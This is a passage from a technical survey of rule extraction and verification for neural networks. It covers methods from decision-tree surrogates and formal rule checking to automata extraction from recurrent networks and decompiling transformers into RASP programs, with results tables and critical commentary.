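| XOR of eight inputs | 100% fidelity, 1,024 conditions | no better than chance |

On the digits, a query-based tree did as well as DeepRED with a tiny fraction of the conditions, though DeepRED also found a single condition with 87% fidelity. DeepRED did better than C4.5 on eight-input XOR, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true, because it could use the network's hidden units. C4.5 had seen only 150 of the 256 possible inputs and could not generalise to the others.

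Any flat list of if-then rules would need DeepRED's 1,024 conditions, because each of the 128 inputs with an odd number of true values requires its own rule with eight conditions. The network, which Zilke built by hand from small two-input XORs, needs only 20 hidden units. Substitution removes the intermediate steps that made the network compact, so the rules match every output but don't show the pairwise method the network used to compute it.

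### Substituting a whole rule at once

ECLAIRE (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021, *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*) avoids this multiplication by replacing each rule as a whole instead of replacing its conditions separately. For each hidden layer, it fits rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer's outputs. For each of these rules, it marks every training example according to whether all the rule's conditions are met, then fits a decision tree that predicts the mark from the inputs. If four rules describe when the mark is true, those four replace the original rule, however many conditions it had. ECLAIRE pools the resulting rules from all layers and classifies each case by a vote among the rules that apply to it.

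Growth by addition makes the running time manageable. For a network with d hidden layers of at most m units, and N training examples, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that the time grows no faster than

d × N³ × m

when ECLAIRE uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5. The main term is easy to derive. A tree fitted to N examples has at most N leaves, so each layer supplies at most N rules. Each rule needs one more tree, and C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m to fit it. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the bound, whereas DeepRED's running time is exponential in depth. Doubling the number of examples still multiplies the bound by eight.

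The experiments used six tasks. The XOR task has 1,000 points with ten features, only two of which determine the answer. MB-ER and MB-HIST involve predicting breast tumour types from gene activity, MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters has 26 classes. PedC5.0, a baseline, queries the network and fits C5.0 rules that predict the network's outputs from its inputs.

| Task | Network accuracy | ECLAIRE accuracy | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE rules | PedC5.0 fidelity | PedC5.0 rules |
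|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 96.6% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
| MB-ER | 97.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
| MB-HIST | 91.2% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
| MAGIC | 86.3% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | – | 91.4% | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Letters | 95.0% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

(The published network accuracy for MiniBooNE is 97.9%, which can't be right. Rules that agree with a network on 94.6% of cases can be at most 5.4 points less accurate than it.)

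ECLAIRE improves on DeepRED. A version of DeepRED that used C5.0 averaged 9,150 rules on XOR and 5,143 on MAGIC, with lower fidelity than ECLAIRE on both. On Letters, this version produced 16,203 rules, which matched the network about as often as random guessing would.

The comparison with PedC5.0 is less favourable, again except on XOR, where no single feature carries information about the answer and a tree therefore has no good first test. On the other two-class tasks, access to the hidden layers raised fidelity by 0.1 to 2 points, but the rule sets were two to ten times as large. On Letters, it lowered fidelity. Even the 89.4% for MB-HIST is weak, because 91.3% of those tumours belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be right more often than the extracted rules are.

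ECLAIRE also has a weaker claim to faithfulness than its place in this family suggests, because it never reads the network's weights. The hidden layers determine what its trees are trained to predict, but each tree is fitted to examples, and the final vote among rules from different layers corresponds to nothing in the network. The objections to surrogates therefore apply to its rules too.

### Keeping the intermediate steps

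*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) fits decision trees between neighbouring layers much as DeepRED does, but it leaves the layers in place instead of merging the results. The output is a program in answer set programming, a language of if-then rules in which "not X" means that X cannot be derived. The program's size grows in proportion to the network's.

Their small example is a network for XOR with two inputs and hidden layers of four and two units. The program, in words, is:

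- The answer is 0 if a certain unit in the second layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- That happens if a certain unit in the first layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 when both are 1.

The first-layer unit is low when both inputs are off, high when both are on, and in between when they differ. A flat rule from inputs to answer would not show this. But the program leaves out part of the computation, because the other three first-layer units also feed the second layer. C5.0 picked one unit whose values separate the cases. To find out whether that unit is responsible for the answer, an engineer would have to change its value while holding the others fixed.

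Trieu and Son tested the method on the ten-feature XOR task from ECLAIRE, using networks with one hidden layer. These are the five configurations they report:

| Hidden units | Training passes | Batch size | Network accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 200 | 32 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 2.3 |
| 128 | 150 | 32 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 200 | 16 | 96.2% | 93.8% | 2.4 |
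| 128 | 150 | 16 | 95.5% | 93.2% | 2.3 |
| 32 | 200 | 16 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 2.5 |

When the answer depended on three features instead of two, the gap widened to between 8.2 and 9.9 points. The networks scored 90.3% to 92.3% and the programs 80.7% to 83.4%.

Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean how close the program's accuracy is to the network's, but models with similar accuracy can be wrong on different cases. In the first configuration, the network errs on 3.7% of cases and the program on 6%. They disagree on 2.3% of cases if their errors overlap as much as possible, and on 9.7% if the errors never overlap. Fidelity in the usual sense, the share of cases on which the two agree, is therefore between 90.3% and 97.7%. For the first network on the harder task, the same calculation gives 75.3% to 91.5%.

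The program did help with design. Trieu and Son scored each hidden unit by how often it appeared in the rules, and found that a few units accounted for most of the total. They then trained a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and it was just as accurate on the harder task (92.1% against 91.9%). Ten units are therefore enough for that task, but because the small network was trained separately, the result doesn't confirm that the high-scoring units were responsible for the large network's accuracy.

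### Rules for networks that classify images

Nobody can follow an image rule whose conditions are the brightness of individual pixels, even if the rule is accurate. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, slides small grids of weights called kernels across the picture. Each kernel produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and kernels in late layers often respond to whole objects or parts of them. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023) uses these late kernels as the conditions in its rules instead of pixels.

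NeSyFOLD reduces the feature map from each kernel in the last convolutional layer to one number for its overall strength. It sets a threshold for each kernel from the average and spread of that number over the training images, then uses the thresholds to turn every image into a row of true/false values. A rule-learning program finds rules that predict the class from these rows. The rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional one, and an interpreter can list the conditions that led to any answer.

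The rules can have exceptions. For example (with invented kernel numbers), one rule might be "bedroom if kernel 12 is on, unless exception 1 holds", and a second might define exception 1 as "kernel 40 is on and kernel 7 is off". Without exceptions, the main rule would have to list every acceptable combination of the three kernels.

"Kernel 12" means nothing to a reader, so NeSyFOLD names kernels automatically. It takes the images that activate a kernel most strongly and compares the active area with outlines of objects that people have labelled. If the active area mostly overlaps beds, the kernel's condition becomes "bed". The names can only come from these labels, and a kernel that responds to patterned fabric might be called "bed" because the fabric in those images was on beds.

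Padalkar and colleagues shortened the rule sets by training the network with Elite BackProp, which makes it rely on a few kernels for each class and so gives the rule-learner fewer conditions to choose from. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) describes *NeSyFOLD-G*, which merges kernels with similar feature maps into one condition.

Turning a kernel's strength into a yes or no also loses information, as it did for MofN's hidden units. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, added a term to the training loss that pushes kernels towards being fully on or fully off for particular classes. Towell and Shavlik had assumed that their units already behaved this way. Compared with earlier methods, the rule sets were 53% smaller on average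 and accuracy was 9% higher, within 3% of the original network's.

### When the conditions are themselves learned

When NeSyFOLD's combined model is used, the rules compute the answer from the kernels, so they explain that step faithfully. They are only a surrogate for the original network, whose last layers they replaced. The rule "bed ∧ ¬sink → bedroom" also explains only how the model got from two detectors to a class, not why the bed detector came on, which is where most of the network's computation takes place. Unfolding the condition into pixels would explain this, but the resulting rule sets would be hard to read, like DeepRED's. Leaving it folded keeps the rule readable, but the reader has to trust that the name "bed" describes what the detector responds to.

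The distributed representations that Craven described make automatic labels for hidden units unreliable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of research on networks' internal workings, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) trace the problem to networks packing more features into a layer than it has units. An automatic label would record the most common feature a unit responds to. Whenever one of the unit's other features appeared, a rule using that label would look wrong or be right for the wrong reason.

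*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method that ties names to conditions more directly. It selects the units that contribute most to a class and turns each into a condition by setting a threshold. For an image network, it then removes regions of a picture to find those whose absence makes the condition false. A person examines the regions collected from many pictures and names what they have in common. For ResNet, a widely used image network, this gave a rule that identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears.

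Removing a region of a picture tests the network directly, so it is better evidence than an overlap between a map and an outline. If hiding the nose turns the condition off, the condition depended on the nose in that picture. Something other than a nose might still turn the condition on in another picture, and a search that starts from pictures of dogs would probably miss it.

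## Exact rules and how to check them

A rule with a high fidelity score can still have exceptions, and TREPAN's users choose how many to tolerate. An engineer who relies on a rule in an aircraft needs to know whether it has any exceptions, including among untested inputs.

### Correct, consistent and exhaustive rules

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines standards for this purpose. Let φ be a condition on a network's input and ψ a condition on its output. The rule φ → ψ is correct for a network N if

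φ(x) → ψ(N(x)) for every possible input x

A single counterexample makes the rule incorrect, however many test cases it fits.

Wurm's other two standards apply to a set of rules. The set is consistent if at least one network could obey all of it, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. These examples are for a network with one number as input and one as output:

| Rules | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
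|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 → output is 0; x ≥ 0 → output is 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x ≤ 0 → output is 0 | Yes | No, because positive inputs have no rule |
| x ≤ 0 → output is 0; x ≥ −1 → output is 1 | No, because the rules clash from −1 to 0 | Yes |

If every rule in a set is correct for the same network, the set must be consistent, because that network obeys it. An inconsistent set therefore contains at least one mistake. But a consistent set can still be wrong about the network it came from. (Older papers use the word differently. In Zhou (2004), *Rule Extraction*, consistency means that rules from different training runs classify test cases the same way.)

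A correct rule reproduces the network's errors along with its successes. Zhou therefore advises anyone who wants to understand a network to ignore the rules' accuracy. Correctness doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the two rules about mismatched debt records were correct for both network A and network B.

Wurm also proves a limit on what rules can capture. If a finite set of rules is both consistent and exhaustive, a ReLU network that obeys it must give the same output for every input. ReLU units, the most common kind in modern networks, output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result holds for m-of-n rules and for rules that compare inputs and outputs, or weighted sums of them, with fixed numbers. Such rules only limit the output to a range of values, so wherever the output varies, another network could give slightly different outputs and still obey every rule.

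The theorem applies to numerical outputs. If only the winning class matters, a finite set of rules can be exhaustive, because a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and each region can have its own rule. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### What the hardness results rule out

Wurm proves that checking whether rules are correct for a ReLU network with rational weights is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case a counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in co-NP. The same result holds for networks whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1.

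The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and a solution makes every clause true. Wurm builds a network with an input for each variable and a unit for each clause. The network's output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so the rule "all inputs between 0 and 1 → output below 1" is correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve these puzzles, and nobody has found one.

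This means that no method can quickly check every rule on every network unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Particular networks could still be quick to check, and slow checks could still finish eventually. If we know which ReLU units are on, meaning that their sums are positive, everything the network computes is a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly search for a counterexample. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns. A solver can skip most of them if the rule's conditions force many units to stay on or off.

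Checking a rule set for consistency or exhaustiveness is at least as hard in general. Monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never lowers the score", are an exception because a network with a constant output obeys all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive. Checking whether a monotonicity rule is correct for a given network is still co-NP-complete. Wurm assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a rule that is correct in theory could fail in the software.

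Finding rules is hard too. Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Golea found the same for learning rules directly from data, so bypassing the network doesn't remove the difficulty. A program can still find approximate rules quickly, as TREPAN does.

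### Learning rules and then proving them

There were earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, although Wurm knew of none. In 1995, Thrun proposed validity interval analysis, which tracks the range of values each unit can take. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of 2 and −1, their weighted sum must lie between −1 and 2. A rule holds if its conditions keep the output within the range the rule predicts.

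Prophecy, a tool from researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University, learns candidate rules from data and then tries to prove them. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method with a small example. The first hidden layer of their network has two units:

- a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The second layer computes c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b). The score for class 1 is c − d, and the score for class 2 is d − c.

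Suppose a is on and b is off. Then c equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d is 0, so the network predicts class 1. This proves the rule "x₁ > x₂ ∧ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 → class 1" for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

For larger networks, Prophecy first has to find promising patterns. The current version runs a dataset through the network and records each unit in one layer, either as on or off or as an exact value (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025). It then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from these records. Each branch that leads to only one answer becomes a candidate rule, such as "unit 3 on ∧ unit 8 off → digit 2".

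Prophecy takes the candidate rule that fits the most examples and passes it to Marabou, a solver for constraints on neural networks. For each of the other classes, Marabou searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but scores higher for that class. It may find a counterexample, prove that none exists or run out of time. The search is limited to a box, the range of values that each input and each unit in the layer took among the examples that fit the rule. A proof therefore doesn't cover inputs outside the box.

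If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the rule, first to the layer's values for one example and then to that example's input as well. The proof always succeeds for the last version, but that version covers only one input, so it is no longer useful as a rule.

The most substantial proofs are in the 2019 paper and concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid collisions. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. A pattern in the fifth layer fitted 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, all with the advice "clear of conflict". Reluplex, an earlier solver, couldn't prove the original pattern. It proved a narrower version within five minutes, but the version used in later proofs fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units.

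They also traced the pattern back to the inputs, which gave 3,600 rules, each covering one flat-sided region. Reluplex proved all of them, taking about a minute for each. But these rules came from only 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule, so describing the whole network this way would take an enormous number of rules.

The patterns were still useful. Reluplex had failed to prove one safety requirement for the network within 12 hours. When the researchers used the patterns to split the problem into parallel jobs, the longest took 2 hours and 10 minutes. They also found a situation, with the other aircraft far behind, in which neither aircraft's speed affected the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and said it was new to them.

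The 2025 version's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the proof is nearly trivial. The rule sets conditions on the ten-unit layer, which appears to hold the final scores for the ten digits. The score for 5 must be above 2,202.6, and the score for every other digit except 9 must be at most 1,778.3, so the conditions already guarantee that 5 outscores eight of the nine other digits.

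A rule about the 32-unit layer was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that no image within the rule's box could score higher for any digit from 4 to 9 than for 2, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. About 5% of the test images that fitted the rule were not correctly recognised as 2s, so the rule may have counterexamples.

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large model that matches images to captions, using 263,168 values from one of its layers. They tested the resulting rules on new images but did not try to prove them. One rule, meant to detect misclassified images, made no false detections in training, but only 36% of the test images it flagged were misclassified.

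### Networks built to be formulas

Even when Prophecy proves a rule, the rule covers only some inputs, and its conditions refer to unnamed units. Another approach is to train a network in which every unit is a logical connective, so the whole network can be read as one formula.

The formulas use Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It has four basic connectives:

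- ¬x = 1 − x ("not")
- x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1) ("and")
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y) ("or")
- x ⇒ y = min(1, 1 − x + y) ("if x, then y")

These agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but can give surprising results for values in between. For example, 0.5 ⊗ 0.5 = 0, so two half-true statements joined by "and" are completely false.

All four connectives add or subtract numbers and cut the result off at 0 or 1. A network unit can do the same. The units in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) output their sum unchanged if it is between 0 and 1, 0 if it is lower and 1 if it is higher. The sum includes a bias, a fixed number that acts as a threshold. Suppose a unit has p weights of +1, n weights of −1 and all other weights 0. It negates the inputs with weight −1, and computes "and" if its bias is 1 − p or "or" if its bias is n.

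A unit with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1 has p = 2, so it should compute x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ ¬x₃. For inputs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its output is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.4. The formula gives the same result, since 0.9 ⊗ 0.8 = 0.7, ¬0.3 = 0.7, and 0.7 ⊗ 0.7 = 0.4. With a bias of 1, the sum would be 2.4, which the unit cuts off at 1, and "or" also gives 1.

Other biases can produce units that are neither "and" nor "or". With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, a unit computes 2-of-3 on true-or-false inputs. The formula (x₁ ⊗ x₂) ⊕ ((x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊗ x₃) describes this unit exactly, but it uses two of the inputs twice. Leandro's method splits such units into chains of two-input units and keeps the chain that comes closest, so the extracted formula may be only approximate.

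Ordinary training rarely produces weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compares three ways of getting them:

- Levenberg–Marquardt is a curve-fitting method that converges quickly near a solution. Towards the end of training, a smooth function pulls each weight towards the nearest whole number. This can fail if the best weights are far from whole numbers.
- Straight-through estimation keeps a fractional copy of each weight but runs the network with a rounded one. Copies above 1/3 become 1, those below −1/3 become −1 and the rest become 0. Training adjusts the fractional copies as if no rounding had happened.
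- Proximal regularisation first trains the network normally, then adds a penalty proportional to w²(1 − w²) for each weight w. This penalty is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. A second penalty favours weights of 0.

Leandro combines the first method with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both enter the sum with a weight of 1, so this step is always "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. The weights inside the layer still have to become whole numbers without help from the skip connections.

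These are the average accuracies over ten trials:

| Task | Levenberg–Marquardt with skip connections | Trials that reached whole numbers | Straight-through | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 6 | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 9 | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 7 | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 7 | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 10 | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 0 | 57.2% | 63.2% |

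The other two methods reached whole numbers in every trial. Most of these results are poor. On heart disease, always answering "healthy" would be right about 60% of the time, and Craven and Shavlik's ordinary networks scored 84.5% on their heart disease task. On five of the six tasks, the proximal method gave the same answer for every case.

Only one trial in all the experiments gave a formula that needed no approximation. It was on MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots by features such as their shape and clothing. The formula is

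¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour)

where each name stands for one particular shape or colour. It classified 97.2% of the test robots correctly. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data, but the rule that defines MONK-3 offers a better explanation. A robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The first part alone misclassifies 12 of the 432 possible robots, which is exactly 2.8%. The formula therefore describes the network perfectly but omits part of the rule the network was supposed to learn.

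Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of the 22 features and was right for 85% of test patients. It predicts disease unless the patient has enough signs of low risk, such as unblocked vessels and a high maximum heart rate. A doctor could work through it by hand. However, the formula came from a proximal trial, and all ten proximal trials in the table scored 60.0%, so either this was a separate run or one of the figures is wrong.

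Restricting the weights makes it hard for a network to distinguish strong evidence from weak. A unit can count blood pressure fully for or against a diagnosis, or ignore it, but can't give it a weight of 0.3. Extra layers don't remove this limit entirely. McNaughton proved that Łukasiewicz formulas express exactly the continuous functions that have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 and are made of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. No formula can therefore express the function 0.5x.

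However, a network doesn't need special training to have an exact formula. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds one for any ReLU network with whole-number weights and biases, provided that its outputs stay between 0 and 1 and it meets a mild technical condition. Networks that compute the same function can give different formulas, but the axioms of the logic are enough to turn one formula into another. The algorithm comes from *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024). It follows the network's layers and can give much shorter formulas than older methods when there is only one input.

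A network doesn't need whole-number weights to have an exact formula if the logic is richer. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) recounts earlier proofs that extended versions of Łukasiewicz logic match networks with rational or real weights. The version for real weights allows a formula to multiply truth values by real numbers. A large trained network could then have an exact formula without losing accuracy, but the formula would contain the network's weights as multipliers and be no easier to read than the network.

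## Programs and automata recovered from sequence models

The rules so far draw their conditions from a fixed list of inputs, such as 13 facts about a patient or 57 positions in a stretch of DNA. Text and computer code come in sequences of any length, which a fixed list can't cover. For example, to recognize eight-symbol strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s, a flat list needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, as it did for eight-input XOR. Strings of nine symbols need another 256 rules, and none of these rules apply to strings of ten.

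A finite automaton covers every length at once. It has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time and moves between states according to a table. For an even number of 1s, two states are enough:

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Reject |

On the string 1101, the automaton moves to odd, even, even and odd, so it rejects the string.

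### An automaton from a recurrent network

Recurrent networks, the usual models for text before transformers, also read one symbol at a time. After each symbol, they update a list of numbers called the state vector. This vector can take a practically unlimited number of values, so extracting an automaton means finding a few states that together reproduce the network's behavior.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a recurrent network as the teacher for L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns automata from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

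Suppose a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so the string 1 must lead to a second state. It rejects 10 and accepts 11, so from the second state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the start. After these five membership queries, L\* has the table above and submits it as an equivalence query. This check is necessary because a network that accepts only strings with no 1s or exactly two would have given the same five answers. For that network, the equivalence query could return the counterexample 1111, and L\* would add states.

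A membership query takes one run of the network, but no one can run it on every string to answer an equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the possible state vectors into regions, starting with a single region, and stepping through the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel. When two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton, some continuation must make the automaton accept one extended string and reject the other, so the researchers run the network on both. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, they have a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and they split it. Every counterexample is genuine, but running out of conflicts doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent.

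On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each. On nine random languages with ten states, eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which split the range of each number in the state vector into two, often produced more than 60,000 states.

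The method did worse on networks that had not learned the intended language. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net". L\* had reached 134 states when time ran out, and its automaton matched the network little better than chance. The counterexamples still exposed errors that the test set had missed.

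Like other surrogates, these automata can't distinguish networks that reach the same outputs in different ways. They can also become very large. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) notes that for a family of nested grammars, the number of states grows exponentially with depth. With two kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, for example, an automaton needs 2,047 states, one for every possible sequence of open brackets. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts that researchers have extracted automata from transformers too. But a transformer does not update a single state one symbol at a time, so a program built from the transformer's own operations is more likely to be faithful.

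### Attention as a programming language

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single symbols, and keeps a vector for each position. Attention moves information between positions. From each vector, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares i's query with the key of every position s up to and including i, which gives each a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then averages the values using these weights:

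weight(i, s) = e^score(i, s) / (sum of e^score(i, t) over all positions t up to i)

If all the scores are equal, the result is a plain average. If one score is much higher than the others, the head in effect copies that position's value. Each layer has one or more heads, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The heads and the network both add their results to the position's vector instead of replacing it.

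In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror these steps. Other researchers later wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from trained weights is harder. *Learning Transformer Programs* and *Weights to Code* (2026) recover programs from transformers with specially modified designs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers them from small, ordinarily trained transformers with the standard design of GPT-2, an early language model.

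Their dialect, D-RASP, starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position's number. It has four main operations:

- Select compares two variables and gives a score to each pair of positions, for example a high score wherever the tokens match.
- Aggregate turns the scores into weights and averages a variable with them. Without a select, it takes a plain average.
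- An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

### An exact translation that nobody could read

Every part of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so the vector at any layer is a sum of terms. Each term comes from a particular route through the network, such as from the input token through one head in the first layer and another in the third. Huang and colleagues give every route its own variable and multiply the weights along it. Most variables have one entry per token or position, so an entry might be the share of tokens that are the letter "a". This largely avoids the problem of naming hidden units.

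Layer normalisation gets in the way. It rescales a vector x before each step, using learned numbers γ and β:

(x − mean of x) / (spread of x) × γ + β

The spread depends on all the terms together, so the sum no longer separates into routes. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division by the spread with a negligible effect on the outputs:

(x − mean of x) × γ′ + β

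If this replacement is exact, they prove, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer on every input.

A model with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Four lines are selects, because the query and the key can each come from the token or the position. The other nine are two aggregates, one element-wise operation, five projects and the final prediction.

Deeper models become very long programs. With four heads, each layer keeps every variable that enters it and adds four new versions, one per head, making five. Splitting the element-wise operation by input doubles this to ten. The two starting variables therefore become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a select for every pair of variables that enters its layer, so the number of lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. A model with four layers of four heads becomes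 a program of 16,201,616 lines. Like the fuzzy-logic formulas for real-valued weights, the translation is exact but not readable.

### Pruning by intervention

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues test which connections the model needs. They replace what passes along a connection with a constant, which carries no information about the input. If the outputs hardly change, they delete the connection.

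Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they give each one an adjustable gate and train all the gates together to minimise

(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less closely. The method first prunes whole heads and layers, then separates the surviving connections into routes and prunes again, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines.

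They then try to replace each remaining table of numbers or learned function with a simple one from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". This worked for 34% of selects, 30% of projects and 19% of element-wise operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the others from charts of their numbers, so even a program of a few lines can take some work to understand.

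Decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must predict the same next token as the model at every position that counted in training, so one differing token in a long answer makes that input a mismatch. This is a strict form of fidelity, but it still allows mismatches on up to 10% of inputs.

The program is also more likely than a surrogate to be faithful to the model, because it is derived from the model's weights and the researchers used interventions to check what could be removed. But they also trained the replacement constants and the layer-normalisation constants. Like MofN's averaging and retraining, this changes the network, so the program describes the edited version. Simplification can also lower the match between program and model. When library functions replaced the learned ones in a program for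 three interleaved majority tasks, the match fell from 92% to 80%, below the researchers' threshold.

### Finding the majority by counting

One of the recovered programs comes from a model with a single layer and head. Its input is a start marker, a string of bits and a separator, and it must output the more common bit. The program has three lines:

1. Take a plain average of all the tokens so far, which gives the share of each token.
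2. Give each bit a score proportional to its share, and ignore the two markers.
3. Predict the token with the highest score.

For the string 10110, the program computes the following at the separator:

| Token | Count | Share | Score (share × 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/7 | 4,286 |
| 0 | 2 | 2/7 | 2,857 |
| Start marker | 1 | 1/7 | ignored |
| Separator | 1 | 1/7 | ignored |

The program predicts 1. It explains why the model works on strings longer than those in its training data, since a longer string doesn't change which bit has the larger share. The program's measured agreement with the model was 100%.

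The same three lines find the most common letter in a string. Huang and colleagues recovered equivalent programs for this task from a one-layer model, whose full translation had 56 lines, and from the four-layer model, whose full translation had 16 million. They also trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different networks of connections, but all ten models gave the same program. Méloux and colleagues had found many explanations for one small network, and some of that variety may disappear when a description leaves out which head performs the computation. Some can remain, however, since two of the copying tasks each gave four different programs.

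Another program handles brackets nested up to four deep, and lists which symbols may come next. Averaging gives shares instead of counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit. The program allows another opening bracket if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of the start marker

An automaton for this language would track the current depth, changing it by one after each bracket, whereas the transformer's program recounts the whole string at every position. The automaton could therefore match every answer and still misdescribe how the transformer computes them. Because the program ignores order, it treats a closing bracket followed by an opening one like a proper pair. The tests used only valid strings, so they don't show whether the original model makes this mistake.

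A program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses two attention steps. The first records which token came before each position. The second finds the earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and outputs the token at that position. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in real language models.

### Which models could be decompiled

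Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they generalised to inputs of up to 150. These are the results for the model that generalised best on each task:

| Type of task | Decompiled, of those that generalised | Decompiled, of those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

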